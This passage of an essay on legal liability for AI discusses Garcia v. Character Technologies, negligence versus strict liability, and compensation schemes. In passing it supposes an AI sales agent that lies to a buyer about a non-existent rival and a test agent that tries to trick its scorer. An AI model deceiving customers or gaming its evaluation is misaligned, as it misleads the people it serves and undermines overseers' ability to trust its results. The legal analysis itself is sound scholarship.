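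An American court did much the same in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case that Gervais and Nay discuss in detail. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, and the lawsuit claimed that the chatbot's design put vulnerable users at foreseeable risk. The company described the chatbot as a neutral tool for users' creative expression. In 2025 the court allowed the case to proceed, focusing on the product's design and what the company should have foreseen. It did not treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive. This preliminary ruling did not establish that the company was liable.

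An objective standard can leave victims without compensation. Gervais and Nay point out that specific negligence may be very hard to prove when a system is opaque and adaptive, and a company that took every reasonable precaution would not be negligent. They suggest compulsory insurance, shared compensation funds or liability for the enterprise as a whole. Like the strict liability List proposes, these would make careful companies pay for harm they could not reasonably have prevented.

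The standard can also miss what was wrong with an act. The buyer who is told about a non-existent rival has been deceived, and a finding that the seller failed to monitor its software does not quite capture that. The law often responds more severely to deliberate wrongs, for example with punitive damages. If the company knew that its agent lied and left it running, a court can find that the company itself was deceitful. If the company did not know, the court must either treat it as if it had meant to deceive or find it only careless. Carelessness seems more accurate, because nobody at the company meant to deceive the buyer.

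Courts still have to consider machine behaviour, since what counts as reasonable care depends on what a system is likely to do. An engineer who expects a test agent to try to trick its scorer will isolate it more carefully than one who expects it only to attempt the task. Expecting such tricks comes from taking the intentional stance, and a court can ask whether the engineer should have expected them.
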